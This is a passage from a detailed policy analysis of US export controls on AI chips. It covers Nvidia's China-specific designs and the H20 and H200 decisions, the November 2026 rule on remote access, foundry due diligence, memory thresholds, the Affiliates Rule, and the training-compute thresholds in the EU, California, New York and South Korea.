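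The density limit doesn't completely solve the problem of many small chips, because it applies only to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. The L2 falls below that, and about ten L2s add up to the TPP of an H100. Clusters of desktop computers got round the older computer limits in the same way, but modern AI training is harder to spread over weak chips. An L2 has slow memory and no fast direct links to other chips, so ten of them would train a large model much more slowly than one H100.

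The 2023 limits hindered training far more than the 2022 limits did. The H800, which met the 2022 limits, had the H100's full computing speed, while the H20, which met the 2023 limits, had 15 percent of that speed.

### Notification for chips in the grey zone

Chips in the middle tier are too weak to refuse automatically, but a well-funded developer could still use them to train large models. BIS created License Exception Notified Advanced Computing for these chips. The exporter notifies BIS before the first shipment to China under a purchase order, and BIS has 25 days to review the sale with other agencies. If they raise no objection, the exporter receives a confirmation number and can ship. Sales for military use don't qualify. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year, compared with only 200 additional licence applications.

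The notification procedure reduces a problem with sharp thresholds by letting officials examine borderline products before they leave the country. But the notification requirement has its own lower threshold, and makers can design products to fall just below it. If the H20 had been just 2 percent faster, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before selling it. Nvidia evidently thought it worth giving up a little speed to avoid a review that might end in refusal.

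Nvidia also released gaming chips just below the limit for China. The definition leaves out chips that are "not designed or marketed" for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800, and above that number a seller can use the notification procedure. Nvidia's best gaming chip at the time, the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 5,285. In December 2023 the company launched a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,707. The next generation's Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, has a TPP of about 4,750.

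A gaming chip can do some AI work, and whether it is excluded depends partly on how its seller describes it. The analogue drug law once had the same problem with powders labelled "not for human consumption". The performance ceiling of 4,800 reduces the risk for chips, because a seller can't exempt a very fast chip through marketing alone. BIS nevertheless asked the public how to define data-centre chips more precisely.

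AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also tried to fit the new limits. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that the company had designed a weaker AI chip for China and asked for clearance to sell it. Officials judged the chip still too powerful to sell without a licence.

BIS also suggested a way to limit links between chips without repeating the mistake of 2022. It asked for designs that would let a chip exchange data quickly within a fixed group of, for example, up to 256 AI chips, but cap traffic out of the group at 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. Each chip might use a cryptographic signature to prove to the others that it belonged to the group. BIS could then exempt such chips from the controls, because a customer could run or train small and medium-sized models on them but couldn't combine thousands to train a very large one. This would limit the size of the cluster, which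 is more closely related to the harm than any property of a single chip. It would also require hardware that a skilled buyer couldn't tamper with, and BIS asked how long that would take to develop and what it would cost.

### Obeying the line or defeating it

Nvidia has consistently said that its chips for China comply with the rules. In 2022 it said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. This defence is stronger than most producers of borderline goods can offer, because Nvidia published its specifications and the government knew what it was selling. Sellers of designer drugs, by contrast, hid what their powders were for. In the 2023 rule, BIS explained that it couldn't rely on companies' diligence in place of new controls because corporate compliance programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

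Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS, warned chipmakers at a defence conference in December 2023 against redesigning chips around a particular threshold. If a redesigned chip enabled China to do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Such a redesign would be avoision, conduct that complies with a rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

Later that month, however, she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, except the most powerful ones, because most would have commercial uses. Her two statements are compatible if the test is what a redesigned chip can still do. By that test, the A800 and H800 largely defeated the purpose of the 2022 rule. The L2 and L20 did not, because Nvidia had removed most of what made a chip useful for training, so a government that had chosen to limit speed had little reason to object to their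 sale.

The H20 is the difficult case. Nvidia had made it 85 percent lower than the H100 on the property that BIS measured, but had also given it faster memory, and BIS did not measure memory speed.

### Why memory matters for running a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set in training, from memory. A model with 70 billion weights stored in one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, so for a single user it can produce at most about 48 tokens a second (3,350/70). The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so its limit is about 57 tokens a second.

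Arithmetic hardly slows either chip. Each weight requires about two operations per token, so generating 57 tokens a second requires about 8 trillion operations a second. The H20 can perform 296 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers.

In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it can read a weight once and use it for all of them. Calculation speed then becomes the bottleneck, and the H20 is much slower than the H100. Serving many users at once is an intermediate case. If the chip only had to read weights from memory, the H100 would overtake the H20 in this example at about 44 simultaneous users. In practice, the chip must also read stored data for each conversation, which favours the H20, especially when conversations are long.

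The measure BIS chose did not fit its purpose from the start. BIS had written that China wanted advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models with military uses, but the measure mostly reflects how well a chip trains them. The gap widened from late 2024, as developers increasingly built models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and trained these models partly by having them generate large numbers of attempts. Both changes made the speed of producing tokens more valuable.

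### Memory limits and the ban on the H20

In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit right next to a processor (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). BIS explained that advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth these stacks provide. The limit was 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, low enough to cover every type of high-bandwidth memory then in production.

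But this limit applied only to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer had packaged the stacks with a processor, only the processor's own limits counted. Chinese internet companies could therefore still buy Nvidia's H20, which contained 96 gigabytes of this memory, even though Chinese chipmakers could no longer freely buy the memory for their own designs. The limit made sense if the aim was to stop China from producing AI chips, but it didn't restrict the chips Nvidia had designed for China.

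The government restricted the H20 by letter in April 2025, about 16 months after Raimondo had promised to act the next day, and left the published definition unchanged. Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth, link speed or combination of the two. It expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. Like the analogue law, which compares new drugs with listed ones, the letter compared other chips with a named product, but it used measurable properties instead of "substantially similar".

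A letter can close a gap quickly, but outsiders can't read it, and the company gets no warning before its inventory becomes unsaleable. Nvidia had at least known since 2023 that this might happen. In August 2025 it responded to the new emphasis on memory as it had to earlier limits, by releasing another version of its top gaming chip for China. This version has the same calculating hardware, but its memory bandwidth is 1,344 gigabytes a second instead of 1,792.

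In July 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20, and it allowed some shipments from August, according to an account of Nvidia's quarterly report in Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales by calling the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and argued that it was useful to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The government was now allowing sales of the same chip it had banned in April because it had changed its view of what the controls were for.

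### Limits drawn around existing products

That change went further in December 2025, when President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. BIS put the decision into effect in January with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters to China and Macau still need a licence, but if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, BIS now considers the application case by case instead of presuming it will refuse.

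BIS names two chips that meet the limits. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent below the TPP limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000. BIS set these limits high enough to allow the two chips it names, just as it had set its 2022 limits low enough to catch a particular chip.

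The most original part of the rule is its treatment of chips made only for China. Its summary restricts the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The detailed conditions don't repeat that date, but they cap exports of a product to China and Macau at 50 percent of what its maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, measured in total TPP since the product went on sale there.

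If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it may therefore ask to export up to half that number, or 500,000. If it designs a version for China and sells none in the United States, it may export none. The rule identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed, memory capacity and peak power consumption, so an H200 with slower links would be a different product, and its allowance would depend on its own American sales. The applicant must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch.

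With earlier redesigns, the maker lost only the difference between what Chinese buyers would pay for the full chip and for the weakened one. Now it would also have to sell twice as many weakened chips in America as in China, although American buyers can choose better ones. A maker could still try to design a mid-range chip that sold well in both countries and stayed just under the limits of 21,000 and 6,500. But the date in the summary would be an obstacle, and the maker would still need BIS's approval, because staying below both limits only gets a chip considered.

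This condition doesn't affect chips that need no licence. A maker can still design a chip for China that falls below the 2023 limits, as Nvidia did with the L20 and L2, provided that the chip's memory or links don't bring it under a letter like the one on the H20.

The January rule also improves how officials check a chip. The 2022 and 2023 definitions relied on the speed a maker claimed in its manual or brochure. Now an independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from every shipment and confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. The laboratory must also be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in any party to the sale.

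The new limits fit the purpose BIS stated in 2026 better than the one it stated in 2022. In 2022 BIS wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips for military uses and surveillance. The new policy allows much of what those earlier rules tried to prevent, since the H200 has the full calculating speed of the H100 and 43 percent more memory bandwidth. In 2026 BIS wrote that its conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and keep exports from delaying American orders or using up scarce factory capacity. A cap tied to American sales fits that purpose quite well, though it limits each product separately and does not measure what Chinese users do with the chips.

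Democrats in Congress called the change a huge mistake that would help China's military and economy, as the Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the United States gains if AI systems around the world run on American technology. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products at the time. That lag doesn't by itself show that selling the chip is safe, because a chip that is old by American standards can still be far better than anything else the buyer could get.

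### The policy in November 2026

Exports under the January policy began slowly. The US government allowed small quantities of H200s for designated Chinese customers from February 2026, and in the quarter that ended in July, licensed H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, as Financiarul reports. In the next quarter, sales to China of the H200 and other licensed chips of the same generation rose to $2.4 billion. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says the halt came despite the American policy of allowing selected exports, and doesn't report that BIS had withdrawn that policy.

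The Chinese government had become the main obstacle to H200 shipments. It restricted imports of the chip to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them. Low shipments are therefore weak evidence of how well the American limits work.

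On 16 November, the day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS issued a rule on chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that rents computing power abroad can use the fastest chips without importing any.

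## Rented computing and chip factories: what a definition of the chip leaves out

A Chinese company can get computing power in several ways that a definition of the chip cannot cover, however well BIS chooses its numbers. It can rent the computing power, have a foreign factory make chips to its own design, or buy American goods through a subsidiary that is not on any list. BIS has had to write separate rules about who uses, designs or buys the chip.

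### Computing power that never crosses a border

American export law governs the movement of things. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. When a company in Shanghai trains a model on servers in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia and only data moves. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" fell outside its regulations because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) notes that cloud companies had worked on that understanding for nearly 20 years.

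BIS wanted to limit access to computing power, but its rules covered shipments of chips. After BIS tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), this was largely due to data centres that served Chinese customers. Import figures alone can't show how many of the chips were rented to Chinese companies, how many were smuggled into China, and how many served local users.

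The Biden administration tried to limit the supply of chips abroad, regardless of who rented them. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and set allocations for many of them. The rule would have restricted renting, but it would also have restricted buyers in friendly countries who had no Chinese customers. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

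That announcement also left room for Chinese companies to buy chips for their own sites abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that about a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China, even at locations outside the country. The guidance concerned buyers and did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

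### The threshold of 12,000,000

BIS dealt with renting directly in November 2026, in the interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November. (An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments.) In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to ensure that nobody could get round the existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries.

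A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips in a group. Covered companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS decides applications case by case.

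The National Law Review article translated the number into hardware, which BIS did not do. It uses a TPP of 15,832 for the H100, which is slightly less rounded than the figure calculated from the usual 989 trillion operations a second.

| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Most units within the threshold | Fewest units above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,832 | 757 (11.98 million) | 758 (12.00 million) |
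| B200 chip | 36,000 | 333 (11.99 million) | 334 (12.02 million) |
| GB200 rack, with 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 4 (10.37 million) | 5 (12.96 million) |
| GB300 rack, with 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 3 (11.66 million) | 4 (15.55 million) |

This limit is fairly low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, though it counted shipments and the new rule counts access. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, comes to about 32 million TPP.

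Developers can still do a lot below the threshold. MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks of reinforcement learning. Those chips have a total processing performance of about 8 million, so a data centre could host the same run today without a licence. The threshold also counts only the capacity a customer has at any one time, not how long the customer keeps it. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, which 757 H100s could supply in about five months instead of the original two. A limit on capacity therefore slows a Chinese developer training a model of that size but does not prevent it, although it is a much more serious obstacle to training a model ten times larger.

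### What counts towards the total

The counting rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, because a threshold on one building would be easy to avoid by spreading the customer's work over several. The links can be physical or digital. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists balancing workloads and replicating data among the signs that sites are linked.

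This solves the problem with the old computer limits, which applied to each machine and so failed when buyers joined many machines into a cluster. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers. If the three sites share nothing, each falls below the threshold, though together they have more chips than DeepSeek used. Training one model across the three sites would be slow. Running finished models for customers and doing small experiments are much easier to divide, so the company would lose little by splitting its order for those uses.

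Lawyers also differ in how they describe whose computing power is counted. WilmerHale's account adds together the access that all covered companies receive at a site, whereas Katten writes of computing power provided to "a" covered company. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre. The data centre's suppliers need a licence if the start-ups are counted together, because their total processing performance is almost 16 million, but not if they are counted separately, at 1.6 million each. Counting them together serves the rule's purpose only if BIS is worried about how much computing power China has in total. If it is worried about who can train the largest models, the start-ups matter much less.

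The rule excludes computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks or suggests products and content for users, if the parties file a report with BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose, and it can't generate new content. Without the exclusion, the rule would cover shopping and video platforms whose recommendations have little to do with military AI. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and a tenant can switch from one to the other without moving any hardware. The exclusion therefore depends on the tenant's use staying the same after the report is filed, which the data centre may find hard to check.

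The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed in Virginia has not left the country and the regulations define a transfer as a change within a foreign country. A Chinese company needs a licence-backed provider to rent 758 H100s in Malaysia, but it could rent the same number in Virginia without triggering this control. The customer gets the same computing power either way, though American authorities can investigate a provider in Virginia much more easily than one abroad, which may be a reason for treating the two differently.

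### Who has to check

A chipmaker doesn't usually know who rents time from the data centres it supplies. BIS expects it to find out by obtaining each data centre's own checks on its clients, including whether a covered person directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. According to the rule's preamble, this is meant to stop companies avoiding the control through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

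The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country if it is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule just by hiring a firm in Singapore to rent the chips and train the model.

The rule also applies to chips that arrived before it was introduced. Data centres that were already giving covered companies "significant" computing power have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't define "significant", though BIS seems to mean anything over the threshold. It also points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

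Smuggling needs a different response because smugglers are already breaking the law. BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need the licence if the supplier reports the shipments every month. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for companies the government has approved in advance.

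The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. It removed the country tiers, the accompanying data-centre authorisation programme and the control on model weights, according to another National Law Review (2026) article. The older controls remain on chips for China and on chips that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS now mainly asks who will use computing power, instead of limiting how much each country can have.

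### Did the 2023 rule already cover renting?

BIS also claims that some of this renting was illegal all along. Its October 2023 rule required a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. In the preamble to the new rule, which Holland & Knight quotes, BIS says this control "has never been limited" to shipments that such a company receives or uses itself. BIS reads "for" as "on behalf of", so the control also applies when the Chinese company bought the chips or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, taking more than 50 percent of its computing power. BIS tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

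The reading has some basis in the text, since "for" is broader than "to", and an operator that fills a building with chips for a single tenant is arguably acquiring them for that tenant. BIS can also reconcile the reading with its earlier advice, because that advice concerned the service of renting out computing power, while the 2023 rule concerned the shipment of chips to the operator.

BIS's conduct since 2023 is harder to reconcile. In the same rule, it asked the public how it should address cloud services used to train AI, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). That would be an odd question if BIS thought three words elsewhere in the rule had settled the matter, at least for large tenants. In May 2025 it issued a policy statement, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025),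 on data centres that train models for Chinese companies. The statement treated supplying such data centres as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, but did not call the rental itself a breach. Even the rule's supporters described it as new. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, praised it for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

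A court would probably be sceptical. The phrase "for an entity" comes from BIS's own regulation, so the relevant case is *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) rather than *Loper Bright*, which deals with an agency's reading of statutes. In *Kisor*, the Supreme Court kept limited deference to an agency's reading of its own regulations, but refused it where a new interpretation would unfairly surprise people. A company that rented out chips in 2024, after reading BIS's advice and its request for comments, could easily argue that it was unfairly surprised.

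The 50 percent test is also a poor proxy for what a tenant can train. If a Chinese company rents 9,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a large data centre, it uses 45 percent of the computing power, and the 2023 control, as BIS now explains it, does not cover it. Yet the rented chips have about 142 million aggregate TPP, nearly 12 times the new threshold of 12 million. Another company that rents 60 of the 100 chips in a small data centre is the primary user and is covered. The new threshold corrects this for shipments from November 2026.

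### Does BIS have the power?

The statute lets BIS regulate the export, re-export and transfer of items. WilmerHale doubts that this authority clearly covers everything in the new rule, because BIS now seems to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies.

BIS's legal position is strong when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will serve a covered company, because the shipment is an export and the statute allows BIS to restrict exports for particular end uses. Its position is much weaker for chips already in place. BIS states that a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a transfer within the country. But if a Malaysian operator accepts a new Chinese client, the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, so BIS has to stretch a word about moving goods to cover a change of customer.

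BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its powers, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access, issue licences and impose penalties. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators from both parties introduced a Senate version, but the bill had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale published its analysis. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

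The lopsided House vote shows little opposition to controlling rented computing, but it doesn't give BIS the missing power to do so. A company challenging the rule could even cite the bill as evidence that Congress thought the existing law didn't reach remote access. That argument has limits, since legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. Enacting the bill would settle whether BIS has the power in future cases. It might also let BIS control access to data centres in the United States, because its power would no longer depend on a chip having left the country.

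### Chips made to order

A Chinese company that can't buy an Nvidia chip can design its own and hire a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. The most advanced foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan, use American technology, so American rules cover much of what they make and require a licence for a fast enough chip, no matter who designed it.

A foundry has difficulty finding out how fast a chip is. BIS's definition depends on peak performance and, for some chips, on whether the designer intends or markets them for data centres. The foundry receives a layout for its machines, usually for one component of the finished product. A designer who wants to avoid the control has reason to describe an AI processor as something else.

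BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) reversed the burden of proof. It presumed that a logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip if the foundry made it on a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. The presumption was deliberately over-inclusive, and many phone processors fall under it. A foundry could overcome it if the chip's designer was on BIS's approved list or met the criteria for an "authorized" designer. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

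The transistor count is a proxy for speed that the factory can calculate itself. The factory multiplies the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre by the area of each die, then adds up the dies in the package. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as having 29.5 billion transistors, just under the limit. Because the count covers the whole package, splitting a chip into several dies mounted side by side doesn't lower it.

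A chip below the transistor limit can still be powerful. A 300-square-millimetre die with the same proportions as the H100 would have a TPP of about 5,800, above the 4,800 that requires a licence for China. The speed limits would still apply to it, since a low transistor count only removes the presumption. But the foundry would again have to rely largely on what the designer told it.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, BIS scheduled the limit to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 when an approved packaging company does the checking. These increases keep ordinary processors outside the presumption as they grow more complex, but they rest on the assumption that the danger of a given transistor count falls at the same pace.

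In November 2026, BIS closed the transistor-count exit to designers located in China, in other countries that BIS considers risky, or in any of the five newly controlled countries, and to designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries. Such designers generally have to be approved or authorised. BIS also added a licence requirement for the advanced chips in question, whatever their destination, if the designer is neither approved nor authorised.

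The change stops a Chinese designer from building chips with just under 30 billion transistors, but it also affects other designers. Holland & Knight notes that designers with headquarters in Israel can't qualify as authorised, and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. A list of trusted designers is harder to avoid than a transistor threshold, because a company can redesign its chip more easily than it can change its owner. However, legitimate designers from countries that don't qualify have to wait for official approval even if their chips are harmless.

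### Huawei's dies were evasion

The best-known case of foundry-made chips reaching a restricted Chinese company did not depend on a gap in a definition. Huawei has been on the Entity List, BIS's list of companies that need licences for American goods, since 2019, and since 2020 TSMC has needed a licence to make advanced chips for it. In October 2024, TSMC-made dies turned up inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies for shell companies that concealed the real customer.

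This was evasion of a law that already covered the transaction. A more precise limit on speed or transistors would not have helped if the foundry believed somebody else had placed the order. The January 2025 presumption does make such deception harder, because the foundry can no longer rely on an unknown designer's description alone.

In May 2025 BIS also said it would presume that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips were made without the required permission. Anyone who uses, sells, finances or services them may therefore be breaking American law, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). This makes products built with the chips harder to sell abroad, though it doesn't recover the dies.

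### Memory chips and the width of a line

Chinese companies can also make chips in China if they have the machines, so BIS restricts the supply of American equipment to Chinese factories that produce "advanced-node" chips. That term needs a separate threshold for each kind of chip. For DRAM, a computer's working memory, the 2022 threshold was a half-pitch (half the distance from one line in a repeating pattern to the next) of 18 nanometres or less.

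Chipmakers don't all measure line width at the same place, and the number they give a manufacturing process is partly a matter of naming. Industry analysts reported that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, put its process at 18.5 nanometres, just outside the definition. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the line-width test with two properties of the finished chip. DRAM now counted as advanced if each memory cell covered less than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, interpreted the new criteria as an attempt to prevent circumvention.

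The new thresholds were close to the old one. A standard DRAM cell covers about six times the square of the half-pitch, so a half-pitch of 18 nanometres gives 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres. But the maker no longer controlled the measurement. If a maker calls its process 18.5 nanometres but the true figure is 17, the cell covers 0.0017 square micrometres and falls inside the definition regardless of the label. Anyone with the chip and a good microscope can check this. The density test also guards against unusual layouts that pack more data into a chip with larger cells.

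However, a process that really was 18.5 nanometres would give a cell of about 0.0021 square micrometres and still escape the rule, so BIS needed to change the numbers as well as the property it measured. It apparently noticed that its first numbers were too narrow. In January 2025 it raised the cell-area limit to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. The new area limit corresponds to a half-pitch of almost 21 nanometres, so half a nanometre more or less on the label no longer matters.

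### Subsidiaries that appear on no list

The Entity List identifies companies by name, much as a drug schedule identifies molecules. Until 2025, a listed company's restrictions did not extend to a legally distinct subsidiary that was not itself listed. A listed company could therefore register a new subsidiary, which costs far less than redesigning a chip, and have it order the goods, as long as the parent was not the hidden buyer.

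BIS replied on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. The rule adds listed parties' stakes together, so it covers a company owned 30 percent by one and 20 percent by another, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. It also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the rule covers B because A is itself covered, even though the listed company's share of B's profits is only a quarter.

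A listed company can still avoid the threshold easily. If it sells its stake in a subsidiary down to 49 percent but keeps the right to appoint the board, it can run the subsidiary as before, because the test is based on ownership, not control. BIS expects exporters to be more careful with such a subsidiary, but the rule doesn't automatically restrict it. The November rule on data centres covers control as well as ownership. This fits the harm more closely, but control is harder for an exporter to establish, especially from a foreign company register that records only shareholders.

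Companies had little time to find a way around the Affiliates Rule, because BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025, six weeks after publishing it. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth mineral exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). It was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the two governments extended the truce in September 2026, and BIS then extended the suspension through 10 January 2027.

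BIS has not withdrawn or revised the rule, and it set aside the public comments for later. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will take effect again when the suspension ends. Until then, a listed company can still buy through an unlisted subsidiary, although BIS has known about the gap and had a rule ready to close it for more than a year.

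## Training-compute thresholds: what the laws count

Limits on chips affect AI models only indirectly, through what people can train or run on the chips. Several newer laws apply to the models themselves. Whether a model is covered depends on its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. Multiplying two decimal numbers is one such operation.

### Selecting models before anyone can test them

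A developer whose model crosses a training-compute threshold may still finish and sell it, but takes on duties such as testing the model, publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. By contrast, selling a Schedule I drug is illegal, and exporting a fast enough chip requires a licence. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, treats the compute threshold as a filter for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny.

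Lawmakers need a filter because they worry about what a model can do, which nobody can test before the model exists. Developers know roughly how much computing they will use, since they have to reserve the chips. A model's average prediction error also falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, but particular abilities are harder to forecast. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers, though for many tasks only a correct answer is useful.

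Compute thresholds also exempt small developers. If H100 chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour to rent, training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, and with 10²⁶ FLOP about $140 million. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model.

A mistake in a filter does less harm than a mistake in a ban. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork. A developer also has less reason than a chipmaker to stay below the threshold, because the duties cost little compared with what it would lose by selling a weaker model. That changes if it can reach the same ability with less training compute. But if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, officials may never look at it.

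### The legal texts in late 2026

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first threshold of this kind. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10²⁶ threshold remains in state laws.

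| Law | Threshold | Revenue condition | Main duties | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft and attack | The European Commission, by delegated act |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; larger developers also publish a safety framework and report their risk assessments | The state legislature |
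| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | As in California | Similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | The state legislature |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, with further criteria on technology and risk | None | Identify, assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | The government, by presidential decree |

The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, but this presumption is rebuttable. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate total training compute before the main training run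 begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has at most two weeks to notify the Commission.

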